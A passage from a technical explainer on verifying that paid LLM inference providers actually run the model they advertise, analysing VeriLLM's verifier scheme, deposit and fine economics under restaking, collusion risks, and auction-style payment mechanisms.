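2. Each verifier replays the full text through its segment. It publishes a Merkle root of its own activations for the last token before it receives the provider's.
3. The scheduler sends the provider's activations to the verifiers. Each verifier compares them with its own and commits to a verdict, which stays hidden for now.
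4. The random function selects positions among the activations. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and their numbers at those positions.
5. A program on a blockchain compares the revealed numbers with the provider's, within a tolerance. If most verifiers reject the answer, it checks that their numbers agree with one another.

Verifiers who pass this comparison share a reward, and those who fail lose part of their deposit. A verifier that skipped the replay has no computed numbers to reveal. If made-up numbers fall outside the tolerance at 10% of positions, the chance that 88 random positions all match is 0.9⁸⁸, or less than one in 10,000. VeriLLM needs somewhat more than 88 positions because it requires only a certain share of them to match. In the experiments, reducing the sample from 1% to 0.2% raised the miss rate from below 0.01% to 1.6%.

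One segment's output activations are the next segment's input, so requiring verifiers to commit first protects against copying only if the verifiers of neighbouring segments don't share what they receive.

Wang and colleagues set the tolerance by experiment. In the verifiers' full comparison, fewer than 5% of exponents may differ, and the average deviation may be at most 0.01. The public spot check allows 8% and 0.02. With the stricter limits, they measured 1.9% false alarms and 0.15% misses. Lowering the limit on exponents to 2% reduced misses to 0.03% but raised false alarms to 5.2%. The 1.9% rate is about 19 times the one in 1,000 that their summary of the security argument gives as an example of how often honest runs might fail. By the payoff condition, false alarms at that measured rate cost an honest provider about 2% of what cheating would save, which is tolerable.

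VeriLLM is also designed to stop a provider from generating text with a small model and then running the claimed model over it. The verifiers of the last segment compute the next token from their own activations and compare it with the provider's. The formula for this test covers only the final token, though Wang and colleagues describe checking several positions elsewhere in the paper. If tokens are sampled randomly, the verifiers also need to know the seed.

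### What VeriLLM costs and whom it trusts

Not all the measurements match the often-quoted overhead of about 1%. A request to a model with 7 billion parameters, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, took 1.37 seconds. Verification took 3.5% of that time, with 33 milliseconds for the verifiers' replay and 15 for the blockchain steps. Wang and colleagues also report a figure of 0.78%, which is close to their separate estimate for signatures and hashes alone. If three verifiers each spend 33 milliseconds, their combined GPU time is about 8% of the time the provider needs.

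The blockchain fees matter more. Wang and colleagues put them at $0.0032 per request on Optimism, a low-cost network built on Ethereum. At 10 cents per million tokens, the 640 tokens in the test would sell for $0.000064, a fiftieth of the fee. Recording every check separately therefore makes sense only for expensive requests. Wang and colleagues mention processing many requests together as future work.

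VeriLLM assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority. If 60% of verifiers are honest and the scheduler draws three, this happens 35% of the time. A provider that thinks a committee has wrongly rejected its answer can therefore demand a second round with a larger committee. By the paper's formula, a committee of 231 is enough to make the second verdict right 99% of the time if 60% of verifiers are honest, and 37 is enough if 75% are.

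The payments make a second round worthwhile only for honest providers. In the example, an accepted provider earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. A provider that disputes a rejection earns 6 if it wins and loses 10 if it doesn't, so disputing pays only if the provider has a better than even chance of winning. When the committee is large and has an honest majority, only honest providers have that chance.

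If every dishonest verifier helps a cheating provider, the provider passes the first round 35% of the time and earns 0.8 units on average, compared with nearly 6 for an honest provider that disputes wrong rejections. Cheating is therefore less profitable than honesty as long as it saves less than about 5.2 units, but a provider that cheated anyway would still give customers many substituted answers. Verifiers can also demand a second round, though the example sets no payment for doing so.

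Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues say that one honest verifier per task is enough, because it could submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error. But they also call such proofs impractical for models of this size, so the system actually depends on an honest majority.

### A deposit can run out

The payoff condition assumes that the provider can always pay the next fine. Many systems instead confiscate a fraction α of whatever remains of the deposit. If audits make no errors, the usual condition for one request is

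pαB ≥ s

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that an expected fine large enough to deter cheating on one request isn't enough for a provider that answers many. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of being audited, each fine takes 20% of the deposit, and the deposit is 500 times what the provider saves by cheating on one request. The expected fine per request then equals the saving. The first fine cuts the deposit to 400 times the saving, which lowers the expected fine to 0.8 times the saving, so cheating pays from then on.

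Shang and colleagues derive a stricter condition, which can be written as

B ≥ s/(pα) + s × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that the provider stays in business for another round. The second term is the total saving the provider can expect in all later rounds. With δ = 0.95 it expects 19 more rounds, so the deposit has to be 519 times the saving instead of 500.

This correction looks small only because Shang and colleagues treat a day as a single round. If a provider answers 10,000 requests a day and can cheat on each of them, it expects nearly 200,000 more requests, so its deposit would have to be nearly 200,000 times the saving on one request. A provider can never lose more than its deposit, so fines alone won't stop it from cheating if its savings can eventually exceed that amount.

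Removing a provider whose deposit has shrunk too far is then a much stronger penalty than the fines. With the same numbers, a deposit falls below a tenth of its original size after 11 fines, or about 1,100 requests. At 10,000 requests a day, a provider reaches that point in less than three hours and loses all its future income. Shang and colleagues conclude that removal makes almost no difference, but this is because 1,100 of their rounds last three years. A simpler remedy would be to make providers restore their deposits before accepting more requests, which keeps the fine at its original size.

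Confiscating the whole deposit at the first offence also closes the gap. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, all the cheating strategies lost heavily under this rule. But with p = 1% and f = 1%, an honest provider gets an average of one false alarm per 10,000 requests, so at 10,000 requests a day it would lose its entire deposit about once a day.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose more frequent audits after suspicious results, larger fines for providers with a bad record, and deposits that providers can still lose for some time after they leave. With a basic fine of 20%, providers in the simulation no longer profited from cheating and then leaving, but steady cheating still raised a provider's income by about 3%. A basic fine of 30% eliminated that gain too.

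Restaking creates another risk because it lets a provider use the same capital as a deposit for several services. The provider can lose that capital only once, so each service may be able to take less from a cheating provider than the size of the deposit suggests.

### Selection, collusion and the judge

A provider that knows which requests the verifier will check can run the claimed model only for those. Proof of Sampling deals with this by drawing the second provider only after the first has answered. In VeriLLM, anyone can confirm afterwards that the scheduler drew fairly. But the scheduler holds the secret key and can compute the assignments as soon as it sees a request, so they stay secret only if it tells no one.

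Proof of Sampling needs few audits even when many nodes collude, provided that the vote after a mismatch is always right. In the example, the required audit probability rises from 0.735% to 1.3% if one owner controls half of all nodes, and to 6.6% if the owner controls 90%. But the assumption of an honest vote is much stronger than it appears in the formula, because an owner with more than a third of the nodes can prevent any result from reaching two thirds of the vote, and one with two thirds can decide every dispute.

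One owner can gain that much influence more easily when new identities are cheap. If anyone can register nodes for free, the number of nodes doesn't show how many separate owners there are. Weighting votes by deposit, as EigenAI does, makes influence expensive but gives more of it to the wealthy. Cheap identities also undermine exclusion, because an excluded provider can return under another name. Shang and colleagues state a condition under which returning is unprofitable, but their proof reverses the inequality in the stated result, so the condition isn't a reliable guide to how much registration should cost.

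Someone also has to settle disputes about noise, as the committee does in TAO, and they need a precise claim from the provider to judge against. If the provider advertised only a model's name, there may be no right answer to whether it should be fined for using an 8-bit cache.

In SVIP, Sun and colleagues (including Zhang, who also co-wrote *Proof of Sampling*) object that such protocols assume all providers act rationally, make no mistakes and don't collude, which may be unrealistic. They point out that one owner may run several providers and have them return matching answers without running the claimed model, and that two honest providers may disagree. They also object that asking two providers doubles the customer's cost, but this doesn't apply when the network repeats fewer than 1% of requests.

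To deter a rational provider, the fine has to exceed whatever the provider gains by cheating, which may be much more than the cost of computing. Alves and colleagues want EigenAI to serve trading programs and settle bets in prediction markets. If changing one answer is worth $10,000 to the provider, a check with p = 1%, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01 needs a fine of more than $1.1 million, so a fine based on the price of GPU time would not deter it.

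### Choosing whom to pay

A customer can also punish a provider by leaving. If the provider makes a profit of 0.1 cents per request and expects a million more requests from that customer, it loses $1,000. That may deter it far more than a typical fine for one bad answer, and leaving requires no deposit, blockchain or vote. But the customer must be able to judge the service and have a better provider to switch to.

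Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, turn this into a formal mechanism. The customer announces the rules in advance and divides its requests into four phases:

1. It sends every provider the same number of test requests and measures the average value of the answers minus their price. In a simulation with a million requests, each provider gets about 4,000 test requests.
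2. It chooses the best provider and tells it the runner-up's score. That provider gets most of the remaining requests as long as its running average stays close to this score or above it.
3. It sends each provider a batch of requests without checking the answers. The chosen provider gets its batch only if it completed the second phase.
4. It sends another unchecked batch, whose size depends on how well each provider did in the first phase.

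The customer rewards good behaviour with unchecked batches. Cao and colleagues expect providers to run their cheapest models on these batches and bill for the longest possible answers. The customer accepts this loss on a small share of its requests to get honest test results and good service in the long second phase.

The chosen provider only has to give the customer as much value as the runner-up would. Suppose honest service is worth 0.8 units per request to the customer, after payment, from the best provider and 0.6 from the runner-up. The best provider can lower its quality or pad its bills until the customer gets about 0.6, and keep the gain. Cao and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee the customer any fixed share of the difference between the two providers' values.

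In the simulation, three providers, each with three models, solved network-flow problems that a program could score. The strategy the theory predicted earned the best provider more than any of the five alternatives tested. The customer got about 76% of the value that the same provider would have delivered if it had been honest throughout.

The mechanism limits how much a provider can gain by cheating, but it doesn't make the provider run the advertised model. In the long second phase, the provider's best strategy may well be to substitute a cheaper one. The customer also has to put a value on every answer, which is easy for network-flow problems but hard for legal advice. Cao and colleagues assume that providers don't collude, although the best two would have a strong incentive to, since a lower score for the runner-up reduces what the winner has to deliver. They also assume that the customer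 keeps its promise to send the unchecked batches, although it would be better off withholding them once the second phase is over.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies similar competition to prices. Providers bid their estimated cost of answering a query, and a platform sends most queries to the cheapest provider that meets a quality threshold. The winner's average profit approaches the difference between its own cost and the second-lowest cost. In tests, this margin ranged from 10 to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. The platform pays for quality it can measure, so a provider with an undisclosed 8-bit model could win the queries if its answers met the threshold.
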